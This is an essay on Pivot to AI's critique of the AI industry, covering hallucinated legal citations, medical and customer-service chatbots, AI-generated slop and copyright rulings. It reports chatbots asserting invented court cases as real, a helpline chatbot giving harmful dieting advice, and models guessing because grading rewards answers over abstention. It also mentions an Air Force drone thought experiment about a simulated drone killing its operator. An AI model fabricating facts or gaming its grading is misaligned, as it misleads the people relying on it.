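# Amy Castor and Pivot to AI on the present-day harms of AI

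## Who writes Pivot to AI and what they argue

Pivot to AI is a news blog, newsletter and podcast that covers the failures of the AI industry and treats the present boom as a financial bubble. It grew out of essays that Amy Castor and David Gerard, two critics of cryptocurrency, wrote in 2023. They argue that the AI that firms, professionals or the public already use does concrete harm, and that warnings about a future machine takeover distract from that harm.

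Castor is a journalist who wrote for the cryptocurrency press before she covered AI. Bitcoin Magazine's *Amy Castor* page lists 103 posts and describes her as an enthusiastic follower of Bitcoin and Ethereum. Her later reporting was much more critical. She kept a timeline of QuadrigaCX, a Canadian exchange that collapsed after its chief executive died. According to NewsBTC's *How crypto journalist covering QuadrigaCX was threatened with lawsuit*, a Swiss-based payment company threatened to sue her for defamation after she wrote that it was holding $9 million of the exchange's money. Gerard is an Australian systems administrator who lives in London. His book *Attack of the 50 Foot Blockchain* (2017) criticized Bitcoin and the blockchain, the shared ledger that such currencies use, and *Libra Shrugged* (2020) covered Facebook's attempt to issue its own currency. By early 2023 the two were covering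 the crypto crash together, and the posts that Gerard tagged with Castor's name report on a series of failing exchanges, lenders and banks.

### From crypto to AI

On 3 June 2023 Castor and Gerard published *Crypto collapse? Get in loser, we're pivoting to AI* on Gerard's site. They wrote that crypto news was slow and that money was moving to AI. Sequoia Capital, an investment firm that had published and then deleted a glowing profile of the crypto entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, now devoted its home page to AI. Paradigm, a crypto investor, had widened its focus to include AI. Castor and Gerard called AI "the same grift. And frequently the same grifters." They ended by promising to return to crypto next time.

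They did go back, but on 12 September they also published a second AI essay, *Pivot to AI: Pay no attention to the man behind the curtain*, this time on Castor's site. Gerard announced it on his own blog and listed "AI is made of people" as one of its themes. Two more pieces followed in November, when the board of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman. Gerard (2024) wrote an April 2024 instalment, subtitled "Hallucinations worsen as the money runs out", alone because Castor was busy.

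The separate site opened in June 2024. Gerard pitched it as "Web 3 Is Going Great, but it's AI", a reference to Molly White's site logging crypto industry disasters. Pivot to AI was also running as a podcast by May 2025, and by April 2026 Gerard's *Pivot to AI* listing showed 333 episodes and advertised the latest foolishness "every weekday". Its motto, "It can't be that stupid, you must be prompting it wrong", mocks a common excuse for bad AI output. The motto also adapts an older joke. In 2023 the pair's paying supporters could ask for stickers that read "Bitcoin: It Can't Be That Stupid". Pivot to AI still seems to cover crypto at times, judging by the title of its *Unreal Engine 6 goes AI, wants to bring back NFTs* (2026). NFTs are tradable crypto tokens that boomed in 2021.

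Castor writes on the *About Me* page of her site that she and Gerard launched Pivot to AI together, that she is now retired and that he carries it on. She gives no date for her retirement; the last posts in her list are from August 2024. In October 2024 The Edict, an Australian podcast, introduced Gerard as "co-editor" of the newsletter, which implies a second editor without naming one. The notes to Stilgherrian's February 2026 episode, *The 9pm S-Bend of Technology with David Gerard*, describe him as the person who "produces" it. Castor shares responsibility with Gerard for the two 2023 essays and for founding the site. How much she wrote for it afterwards is unknown. Gerard alone is responsible for the April 2024 essay and for what he has said on his own in later interviews and episodes.

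The account of their position below is based on the essays, hosts' notes about interviews with Gerard and some episode titles, rather than on the whole blog. The blog's daily posts may well qualify or extend this account.

### The case in five premises

The essays are polemics, full of jokes and insults, and they never number their claims. Their argument comes apart into these premises:

1. Large language models produce plausible text with no regard to whether it is true.
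2. Firms deploy them anyway, to cut labour costs and to attract investors.
3. The resulting harms are already visible.
4. Scenarios in which AI destroys humanity come from science fiction and are remote from current technology.
5. Talk of doom serves the industry, because it turns attention away from the harms.

Premises 1 to 3 are about the present, and a reader could accept all three while rejecting 4 and 5. The essays combine the two sets into one argument.

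Developers train a large language model on vast amounts of text to predict which token, a word or piece of a word, is likely to come next. The model builds a reply by repeatedly picking a likely next token. Castor and Gerard call ChatGPT "a stupendously scaled-up autocomplete" and say it does not distinguish truth from falsity. People usually speak of a hallucination when a model presents something false as fact, such as a court case that does not exist. They object to that usage because the model produces its correct answers in the same way as its wrong ones. Gerard later went further, arguing that all output is hallucination because facts are not a type of data in these systems.

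This claim is about how the models produce output, and it leaves open how often that output is wrong. Gerard allows that a model whose input is mostly facts has a better chance of producing something other than nonsense. If every output counts as a hallucination, the word no longer distinguishes a false citation from a real one. A lawyer or a patient needs to know how often the output is wrong and whether anybody checks it. The April 2024 essay says that hallucinations were getting worse, but gives no measurement. It cites a "vision" that it says did not come from "any nameable person", backed by unnamed others in the field, which reads like an anonymous tip from an insider.

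Castor and Gerard also concede that the "tech itself is interesting and does things." They add that the tools would not be causing such problems if the text and images were not plausible. Their argument depends on that plausibility, because a chatbot that produced obvious gibberish would fool nobody.

Their background shows most in the second premise. Venture capital firms buy stakes in young companies, hoping that a few big winners will pay for the many failures. They get their money back through a "liquidity event", usually a sale of the company or a stock market listing. Castor and Gerard argue in the September essay that hype can bring about such an event whether or not the product works. They report that venture investors put more than $40 billion into AI startups in the first half of 2023, while total venture funding fell by half from the year before. By comparison, the US Department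 of Defense, which had paid for most of the earlier AI booms, requested $1.8 billion for AI in its 2024 budget. They say many of the new companies did little more than pass queries on to OpenAI.

On this view, investors are buying the prospect of cheaper labour. The June essay cites the screenwriters then on strike in Hollywood, who suspected that studios would have a chatbot draft a poor script and then pay writers less to fix it. The September essay adds that people still do much of the work out of sight, and concludes that AI "doesn't remove human effort" but "just makes it much more alienated." Workers in African countries label training data and rate chatbot replies for a subsidiary of the data company Scale AI. Facebook's assistant M passed hard queries to people, who ended up answering over 70% of queries. Kaedim, a startup that said it used machine learning to turn sketches into 3-D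 models, paid human modellers $1 to $4 per 15-minute job.

These cases show that some companies oversold their automation, but not that the industry in general sells products that fail, since a company can want to pay its staff less and also own a tool that does the work. For the broader claim, the authors rely on a forecast. The September essay argued that the technology was "running out of steam": OpenAI had taken three years to get from its model GPT-3 to GPT-4, adding AI chat had barely changed the number of people using Microsoft's Bing search engine, and visits to ChatGPT's website fell 10% in June 2023. The forecast was a poor guide, because the models kept improving quickly and very large numbers of people came to use them.

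The financial forecast has been little better on timing. In April 2024 Gerard repeated an estimate by the technology writer Ed Zitron that the bubble had about nine months left, and said it matched the gossip he was hearing. In September 2026 he was still predicting the crash. *The AI Scam and the Coming Crash*, from the New Zealand podcast 1/200, reports him as saying that the bubble must burst at some point, and that this is more a financial and economic story than a technical one. Stupid Sexy Privacy, another podcast that had him as a guest, similarly reports his view that AI is a scam like crypto, backed by venture capital. The bubble could still burst, but a crash would be evidence about prices and profits, and would not make the harms in premise 3 any more or less real.

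The June essay uses the ELIZA effect to explain how a machine that produces text without regard to truth can end up harming people. The effect is people's tendency to read understanding into a program that converses even slightly well. It is named after a 1966 chatbot whose author, Joseph Weizenbaum, was alarmed by how readily ordinary users fell for it. Castor and Gerard argue that better chatbots make the effect stronger. In one of their examples, a professor at Texas A&M University suspected his students of using ChatGPT and asked ChatGPT whether it had written their essays. It replied that it might have, and he gave the students zero. The false output harmed them only because someone with authority over their marks believed it. One student then asked ChatGPT the same question about the professor's own doctoral thesis and got the same answer. The university reversed the marks.

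Their other examples include lawyers who filed invented precedents and an eating-disorder helpline that replaced its staff with a chatbot. The September essay lists many uses of AI for spam, which most people would now call slop, meaning low-quality AI-generated text, images, audio or video published in bulk. Castor and Gerard also complain that OpenAI used its training text without the writers' permission. Developers gather much of this kind of text by scraping, the automated copying of material from the web. In the United States, whether they can legally scrape text to train a model depends heavily on fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without the copyright owner's permission. On environmental harm, Castor and Gerard cite the Associated Press in reporting that Microsoft's water use rose 34% between 2021 and 2022 and that a conversation with ChatGPT consumes about half a litre.

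Premise 4 turns to existential risk from AI, the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. The June essay says it is "not impossible" that AI might take over the world and turn everyone into paperclips (a stock example of a machine pursuing a trivial goal without limit), but that "our technology is not within a million miles of that". It then traces the idea to tales of slave revolt, going back through Karel Čapek's robot play *Rossum's Universal Robots* (1920) to *Frankenstein* (1818). It traces the modern warnings to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer behind the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and ridicules his qualifications. Only the point about distance bears on how large the risk is, because the danger may be real even if the story is old and its main proponent lacks credentials.

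The authors' best illustration was a news item from that same week. A US Air Force colonel had told a conference about a simulated drone that killed its operator because the operator kept vetoing strikes that would have earned it points. Vice reported this as a real test. The Air Force denied running any such simulation, and the conference's hosts explained that the colonel had been describing a thought experiment. The episode shows how ready the press was for such a story, but we can learn little from it about whether a future system could behave that way.

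Premise 5 is the distraction argument, the claim that talk of existential risk draws attention and resources away from the harms AI is causing now. The June essay argues that people promote doom as an excuse to ignore real-world problems, such as climate change, while they make money by worsening jobs and products. Castor and Gerard point to Altman, who told a US Senate subcommittee that AI could threaten humanity's existence and proposed licences for large providers such as his own company. Around the same time, he said OpenAI might leave Europe if it disliked the rules there, which Castor and Gerard thought addressed what AI companies were actually doing wrong. They also trace the funding behind the Statement on AI Risk of May 2023, a 22-word statement that ranks extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that promoted it, got about 90%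 of its funding from Open Philanthropy. That foundation's main funders, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, drew part of their wealth from Asana, a software company that Altman had largely financed, according to the essay.

Such a chain shows who knows whom, but not why several hundred people signed, and the authors insist that Yudkowsky is "completely sincere". This is compatible with their argument, because a sincere warning may still be useful to a company that wants a particular kind of regulation. The argument does require that attention actually moves from present harms to remote ones, and the essays support this claim with motives and connections but no measurement.

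Gerard's tone on the subject has not softened. An April 2026 episode of Pivot to AI is titled "AI doomsday cultist throws Molotov at Sam Altman's house", and its tagline is about a "nothingburger so tasty it destroys the Earth". The joke goes back to the September 2023 essay's opening quotation, which compares talk of AI risk to Ronald McDonald buying a bunker because his next burger might be too delicious for society to survive.

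### Function before ethics

In the September essay, Castor and Gerard complain that scholars and policy-makers tend to discuss the ethics of deploying a system on the assumption that it does what its makers claim. Their rule is that "[e]thical considerations come after you've checked basic functionality." They take this point from *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, a 2022 paper which found that AI systems are often "constructed haphazardly, deployed indiscriminately, and promoted deceptively".

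Suppose a city is considering buying software that predicts which tenants will fall behind on their rent. A debate about whether it is fair to act on the predictions assumes, as the seller claims, that the predictions are good. If they are no better than chance, no benefit offsets the harm to tenants the software wrongly flags, and the debate has mainly advertised the product. Pivot to AI is impatient with talk of AI doom for a similar reason, since a regulator who plans for an all-powerful machine has trusted the industry's account of its own product.

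The rule is to "test and measure", so any verdict is provisional. A system may fail at one task and do well at another, or fail in 2023 and succeed in 2026, so the authors' early judgements need checking again like anyone else's. They applied the test to GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. GitHub told them that it encourages its own employees to use Copilot, with due care, and they knew other coders who found it far less work than writing routine code by hand. They also noted that Google had forbidden its programmers to use code from its chatbot Bard. The June essay had already said that Copilot's code "frequently works", but also that the tool was a good way to write security holes and could reproduce other people's code in breach of their licences. Copilot therefore largely passes the first test, but the questions about ownership and safety remain.

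## False output in courts, medicine and customer service

Castor and Gerard claim that a chatbot's correct answers are "hallucinated" in the same way as its wrong ones. If so, nothing inside the model separates a real precedent from an invented one, and somebody has to check every answer. Researchers have since tested this by looking inside language models, and the claim is partly right.

### How a model invents a court case

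Suppose a lawyer asks a chatbot for a decision that let a passenger sue an airline after the usual deadline. Case citations follow a rigid format that includes the parties' names, volume and page numbers, a court and a year. The model's training text contained many citations, so it gives a high probability to tokens that fit both the format and the subject. If a suitable case appeared often enough in that text, the most likely output is a citation to that case. Otherwise, the model still produces something that looks like a citation, even if no such case exists. Unless developers add a separate check, the system doesn't compare the citation with a list of real cases.

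*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that cleaner training data would not solve this. Three of the four researchers work at OpenAI. A model can learn spelling, or the format of a citation, from examples. Other facts, such as birthdays, are arbitrary, and knowing a million of them does not help anyone work out the next one. The paper proves a lower bound on errors about such facts after the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. The error rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appeared exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appeared once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every sentence it trained on was true. The page number of an obscure judgment seems to be the same kind of fact.

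Some theorists go further and call hallucination inevitable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarizes a proof that every large language model must hallucinate on some inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, say "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinate. They argue that hallucination persists largely because of how developers grade models. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores better on average than declining to answer. They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each mistake. At *t* = 0.9 the deduction is 9 points, so an answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − (0.2 × 9) = −1, which is worse than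 the zero for declining.

This remedy only works if something in the model distinguishes a good answer from a guess. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested that in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, using two small open models and 12,293 factual questions. They blocked the flow of information from the name in the question to the point where the model produces its answer, and measured how much the output changed. For example, the names Barack Obama and Chicago often occur together, and the model reaches the false statement that he was born there by nearly the same internal route as the true statement that he studied there. The internal pattern is different when the model gives a birthplace for somebody it has no information about. Automatic detectors were good at catching these unsupported answers, scoring 0.86 to 0.93 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On errors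 like the Chicago one, they scored only 0.48 to 0.69 for one of the models.

In that model, 1,406 of 8,787 wrong answers, or 16%, were of the Chicago kind. The exact split depends on a threshold the researchers chose, and the share was higher for famous subjects. Still, most wrong answers in this experiment were produced differently from the right ones.

The warning signal often fails to stop the answer. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, compared the tendency to answer with the tendency to decline in ten fairly small models, just before the first word of the reply. The gap between the two separated answerable from unanswerable questions better than chance in every test, yet the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable ones. Components that push towards an answer act in the network's early layers, while those that push towards declining act later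 and often too weakly. *PhantomBench* (2026) reports a related gap in behaviour. Models invented a meaning 33.4% of the time when asked what a non-existent concept meant, but went wrong only 16.2% of the time when asked whether the concept existed.

Castor and Gerard were right that fluent text is no evidence of truth, but wrong to suggest that a model's errors are all the same internally. Developers can address many of these errors, though how much they have done so far varies by task.

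Search helps because the model can copy a citation from a document it has retrieved. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which chatbots without search hallucinated on 58% to 88% of questions about federal court cases. Specialist legal research tools, which retrieve documents, erred 17% to 33% of the time in a 2025 article cited by UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The two studies asked different questions, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of how much search helps. Kalai and colleagues add that when a search finds nothing useful, the usual way of grading models still rewards a guess.

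Newer models do not always do better. AI coding assistants sometimes recommend software packages that do not exist, which is dangerous because an attacker can publish malware under the invented names. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) found that five recent models invented between 3.63% and 5.02% of the packages they mentioned, while the best model in a 2024 test invented 3.59%. None of the five is among the strongest models now available, so the result is little evidence of how those perform, but it is relevant to the cheaper models that many products run on.

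### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata's lawsuit against the airline Avianca made invented citations famous. Mata said that a serving cart had injured his knee on a flight, and Avianca asked the federal court in Manhattan to dismiss the claim as too late. Mata's lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to look for precedents, and a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the resulting brief in March 2023. Avianca's lawyers could not find several of the cases it cited. When the court ordered copies, Schwartz and LoDuca submitted text that ChatGPT had generated. Schwartz had asked the chatbot whether one of the cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, was real, and it had replied that it was. The Texas A&M professor made a similar mistake with his students' essays.

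Castor and Gerard wrote about the case while Judge Kevin Castel was still considering a penalty. On 22 June 2023 he fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. He punished the lawyers for failing to check the cases and, above all, for standing by those cases after others had questioned them. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool.

The invented case then got into the legal databases. Castel had attached the text of *Varghese* to his order as a warning. According to UNC Law Library, both Westlaw and Lexis, the main American legal research services, loaded it in full, with links to other fake cases. They removed the text within days.

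### What the count of cases can show

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and scholar, began collecting such cases in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were really a problem. His database held 149 cases that June and 690 by mid-December, according to *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (eDiscovery Today, 2025). *Would you hire the lawyer who just got sanctioned for using AI?* (Smyth, 2026) reported more than 1,300 cases worldwide by May 2026, and *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives a total of 2,334 on 23 November.

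Penalties have grown too. In a family dispute over an Oregon winery, two lawyers submitted 23 false citations and eight invented quotations. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* (2026) lists the sanction as $95,000 for the other side's legal fees plus a further $15,500. The total, usually rounded to $110,000, was apparently the largest sanction for fake citations up to that point.

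None of this tells a lawyer how likely a chatbot is to invent a case. Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, generally includes only decisions in which AI produced false material, and warns that the universe of fake citations is wider. To get an error rate one would have to know how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI, and what share of the bad ones a court noticed and wrote about. Nobody knows either number. With made-up values for both, the same 2,334 cases give very different results:

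| Filings prepared with AI (assumed) | Share of bad filings that courts record (assumed) | Implied number of bad filings | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 4,668 | 0.47% |
| 100,000 | 5% | 46,680 | 47% |

The second row is a hundred times worse than the first, and we can't rule out either from the database. Detection could easily be poor, because an opponent may not look up every citation, a case may settle before anyone does, and a judge who spots a fake may ignore it. A real case cited for something the court never decided is harder to notice than a case that doesn't exist.

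The trend is a little more informative. Robert gives Charlotin's quarterly figures for 2026 as 462, 435 and 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin credits better models for most of the fall and says there are not "that many cases, all things considered". This judgement carries weight because Charlotin keeps the list, and it counts against the view that the problem only gets worse. But the counts for the latest quarters may still rise. If these figures cover the whole database, 1,390 of its cases date from 2026 and 944 from earlier years. It held only 690 in mid-December 2025, so in that case many older cases must have been added late.

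Academic references are easier to measure because researchers can check them in bulk. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations in 2025 were hallucinated. That is about 0.13% of all the references audited, but the share for 2025 must be higher because the audit also covered other years. The error rate of chatbots must be higher still, because the audit included papers whose authors never used one.

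### Who is to blame

Defenders of the tools usually say that a careful lawyer checks citations, so the fault lies with the user. NYSBA's article takes broadly this view: there is no shame in using generative AI, and the trouble comes from failing to verify its output. Courts mostly agree. One New York lawyer who had cited 23 fake cases told an appeal court that 90% of the citations were accurate, and the court fined the lawyer $5,000 for the fakes.

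In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn examined 114 American cases from Charlotin's database, up to October 2025, in which a lawyer's filing contained errors that a court or an opponent attributed to AI. Of the 129 firms and offices involved, half were solo practices and another 40% had no more than 25 lawyers. Most American law practices are small, so these figures don't show that small firms are more careless, though they do have fewer people to check a draft. The tool was named in only 34 cases, 18 of which involved ChatGPT, and that share may only reflect ChatGPT's popularity.

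Pfefferkorn holds lawyers responsible for what they sign, but she also blames companies that oversell their products. Smyth, general counsel of LexisNexis's legal business, instead distinguishes general chatbots from specialist tools connected to legal databases, which her company sells. Six of the 34 cases involved AI tools from Westlaw and three involved tools from Lexis. The 17% to 33% error rates also come from products of this type, so although specialist tools may well be safer, their users still have to read the cases.

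Blaming the user also leaves out most of the people involved. Pfefferkorn found another 160 American cases in which the litigants had no lawyer, and their share was about 60% in UNC Law Library's figures from June 2026. These people have no training in checking precedents and often no affordable alternative. Clients suffer as well. In Alabama, according to Smyth, a family's trust appeal failed after their lawyer cited cases that did not exist. The user may deserve the blame in such a case, but someone else is harmed, and it happened because the output was convincing enough to file. Castor and Gerard made a similar argument in 2023.

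Large firms with plenty of staff make the same mistake. Deloitte's Australian firm wrote a 237-page report on the welfare system for the country's employment department, for about $290,000, which Pivot to AI covered in an October 2025 episode. *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025) describes how Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed that the report credited a colleague with a book outside her field that he had never heard of. The book and several academic papers in the references did not exist, and the report also contained a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed that it had used an OpenAI model, and agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee. It maintained that the findings and recommendations were unaffected. That may be true, but the department had also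 paid for supporting evidence, and some of it did not exist.

### Medicine

Castor and Gerard's main health example is Tessa, a chatbot offered by the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity. In spring 2023 the charity told its helpline workers, who had just formed a union, that it would close the helpline. One worker called this union busting. The charity cited the growing number of callers in crisis and the legal risk they brought, and recommended Tessa among other resources. In late May Sharon Maxwell, a campaigner who had herself had an eating disorder, tried the chatbot. It advised her to lose one to two pounds a week by eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day. Such advice can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. Maxwell published her account, and the charity took Tessa offline on 30 May.

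Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis originally designed Tessa to choose from replies that people had written. In a randomized trial with about 700 women at risk of eating disorders, it reduced their worries about weight and shape. Cass, the company that ran the software, later added a feature that used generative AI to answer questions. The charity therefore had good evidence for the original chatbot, but its users met a version that differed in an important way. Under the authors' rule that function comes before ethics, the altered chatbot needed a new test.

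Tessa is a single case, and larger studies of medical AI give mixed results. In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. They randomly assigned each person to use one of three chatbots or whatever source that person would normally use. The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the group without chatbots. The failure was mostly in communication, because people left out important details or did not pick the right suggestion from the several a chatbot offered. A more accurate model would not necessarily fix this problem, and testing the model alone would not reveal it.

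*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) reports a trial covering 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, where a model reviewed clinicians' notes and flagged possible mistakes. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. OpenAI, whose model the clinics used, took part in the study, and patients' own reports of recovery did not differ significantly between the groups. The benefit is still sizeable, and the design probably matters, because the model's output went to a trained person who could reject it, while Tessa's went straight to someone who might be ill.

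Many doctors now also use AI to write up consultations. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had clinicians check 12,999 sentences in notes that a model had written from transcripts. They found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences, and rated 44% of these as serious enough to affect a patient's care if left uncorrected. If errors were independent, a 30-sentence note would have a 36% chance of containing at least one. To judge whether that is acceptable, one would need to know how often doctors' own notes are wrong, and how carefully tired doctors check drafts that contain few errors.

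### Customer service

Customers have even less reason to doubt a company's own chatbot. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could book at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. But the airline did not give the discount after travel, as it stated on another page of the site, and it refused to pay. Moffatt took the dispute to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia.

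Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. In February 2024 the tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, said this suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and he rejected the argument. He ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

The decision may not be an example of AI hallucination, though people often cite it as one. Moffatt used the chatbot in the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its system worked. The chatbot could have been an old-fashioned program with an out-of-date script. This makes little difference to the question of blame. Air Canada also said that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on its website, and Rivers answered that a customer had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate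 and another was not.

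## AI slop, copyright, and harm to workers and journalism

False output mostly hurts the people who rely on it, but Castor and Gerard also describe a harm to creators that can grow as the output improves. Developers train models on the work of writers, artists and musicians, and other people use those models to make cheap substitutes. Buyers save money, while the original creators lose income. In June 2023 Castor and Gerard wrote that the important questions about AI art are "who's getting paid, who's getting ripped off", and who is running a grift. They claimed that investors fund AI art only as a way to avoid paying creators.

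The argument makes two separate claims, that AI developers copied work without permission and that their models displace the people who do such work. A copywriter could lose work to a model trained entirely on licensed text, and training on pirated novels might never reduce novelists' sales. Copyright cases are mostly about what developers owe for the work they copied, so figures on listening, pay and web traffic are better evidence of whether AI output displaces anyone.

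### Slop

In their September 2023 essay, Castor and Gerard listed the uses of AI they had found in the press: web pages filled with ads, Kindle books, fake news sites, scam calls in cloned voices, Amazon reviews, tweets, videos that advertise malware, Etsy shops and science fiction stories. They concluded that people use large language models "overwhelmingly" for spam. A list of press reports cannot show that spam is the main use, and OpenAI's study *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) found that practical guidance, looking things up and writing made up nearly 80% of consumer conversations. But the study excluded the API, which a spammer would use to generate text in bulk, so it doesn't measure how much AI-generated text is spam.

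Their last example shows that slop can do harm even if nobody reads it for pleasure. Clarkesworld, an American science fiction magazine, pays by the word and considers stories from unknown writers. In February 2023 its editor, Neil Clarke, closed submissions after receiving about 500 machine-written stories that month, alongside about 700 from people. Such a story takes a minute or so and almost no money to generate, but an editor still has to spend time opening and rejecting it. Writers lost a place to sell their work until Clarkesworld reopened the following month.

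Deezer, a French music streaming service, has measured the same problem on a much larger scale. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days. Yet these tracks account for only 1% to 3% of streams. Deezer received about 10,000 a day in January 2025. When the figure reached 30,000 later that year, AI tracks made up about 0.5% of streams, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Nearly a third of all tracks uploaded to Deezer*.

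The number of uploads shows how cheap the tracks are to make and how much sorting platforms have to do. The share of streams is a better measure of harm, because a track that nobody plays doesn't reduce musicians' income. Platforms pay royalties from a limited pool, so money paid for fake listening leaves less for everyone else, according to WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. Most listening to AI tracks seems to be fake. Deezer found that up to 85% of streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, typically generated by bots that play a track repeatedly to collect royalties, compared with 8% of streams across its whole catalogue.

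Suppose AI tracks get 3% of streams and 85% of those are fraudulent. Then 2.55% of all streams are fraudulent plays of AI tracks, and 0.45% are real people listening to AI music. If a platform divided €1 million in proportion to streams and caught none of the fraud, it would pay the fraudsters €25,500. Deezer withholds payment for the fraud it detects, and its *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) calls the remaining effect on human artists' royalties "minimal".

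Deezer attributes the low share to keeping the AI tracks it detects out of its recommendations and playlists, so the figure does not show that listeners have rejected AI music. In a survey Deezer commissioned from the polling company Ipsos, 97% of 9,000 people failed to tell AI songs from a real one in a blind test. AI tracks might therefore take a much larger share on a service that recommended them freely. Deezer sells its detection tool to other companies, so it has a commercial interest in presenting the problem as large and its solution as effective. It says the tool wrongly flags fewer than one in 10,000 human-made tracks, which would mean fewer than nine a day if people upload about as many human-made tracks as AI ones.

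According to a study for CISAC, a confederation of royalty-collecting societies, which Deezer also cites, nearly 25% of creators' revenues are at risk by 2028. The figure is a forecast of possible losses, and it comes from an interested party.

### Copyright

Castor and Gerard complain that OpenAI never asked writers for permission to train on their work. This is broadly right about in-copyright books and articles, although some training text is old enough to be free for anyone to use, and developers have since licensed more of their training text. But copying without permission may still be legal as fair use. American courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original, how much of it was copied, and the effect on the market for it. A "transformative" use, meaning roughly one that serves a new purpose and does not simply replace the original, helps the defendant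 on the first factor.

Two federal judges in California applied this test to large language models in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued the company that makes the chatbot Claude. Judge William Alsup ruled that training on their books was fair use and called it "spectacularly" transformative, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Landmark Ruling on AI Copyright*. He also allowed Anthropic to scan printed books it had bought, since the scans replaced the paper copies, which it discarded. But he held that keeping pirated books in a central library was infringement. He also found that training did not displace market demand for the originals (Chauvet and Mottahed, 2025, *District Court Finds That Using Copyrighted Works to Train Large Language Models*).

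Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, the largest known settlement of an American copyright case, and a judge gave final approval in July 2026. The company will pay about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, and ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of them. The court had already ruled that the training was lawful, so the settlement is not a payment for training, though people sometimes describe it that way. Another developer could avoid this liability by buying one copy of each book, which would earn the author very little.

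*Kadrey v. Meta*, decided two days after *Bartz*, was also a win for the developer, but Judge Vince Chhabria reasoned very differently. He thought that training on protected work without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, because a model can flood the market with competing works and so reduce people's incentive to write. The 13 authors who sued Meta lost largely because they offered almost no evidence of this. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* stresses that both decisions depended on the evidence before each court.

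Chhabria's theory, now usually called market dilution, is close to Castor and Gerard's economic complaint. A romance writer could lose sales to thousands of machine-written romances even if none copied a sentence of hers. Alsup rejected the idea, likening it to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce more competition for authors. Kang (2026), in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, makes a related objection for Authors Alliance, a group that generally favours broad fair use. She warns that a rule designed for AI would not stay confined to it. A person who reads a hundred romances and writes twenty also adds to the competition, and copyright has never forbidden that.

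Supporters of the theory can answer that no person could produce a million books. But that much output would be just as harmful if the model had learned only from books in the public domain. If the worry is lost income, copyright may be a poor way to address it.

The ruling against ROSS Intelligence was the opposite of the rulings in the California cases. ROSS, a startup that has since closed, built a legal search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters's Westlaw. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a judgment. ROSS hired a contractor to produce about 25,000 training memos, each pairing a legal question with good and bad passages from judgments. The contractor took many of the questions from headnotes, and a trial judge found that ROSS had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes.

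On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, upheld that decision. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote that the headnotes were original enough for copyright protection and that the copying was not fair use, because ROSS had used them for a very similar purpose and hoped to compete directly with Westlaw. ROSS had advertised itself against Westlaw, and some law firms had switched to ROSS.

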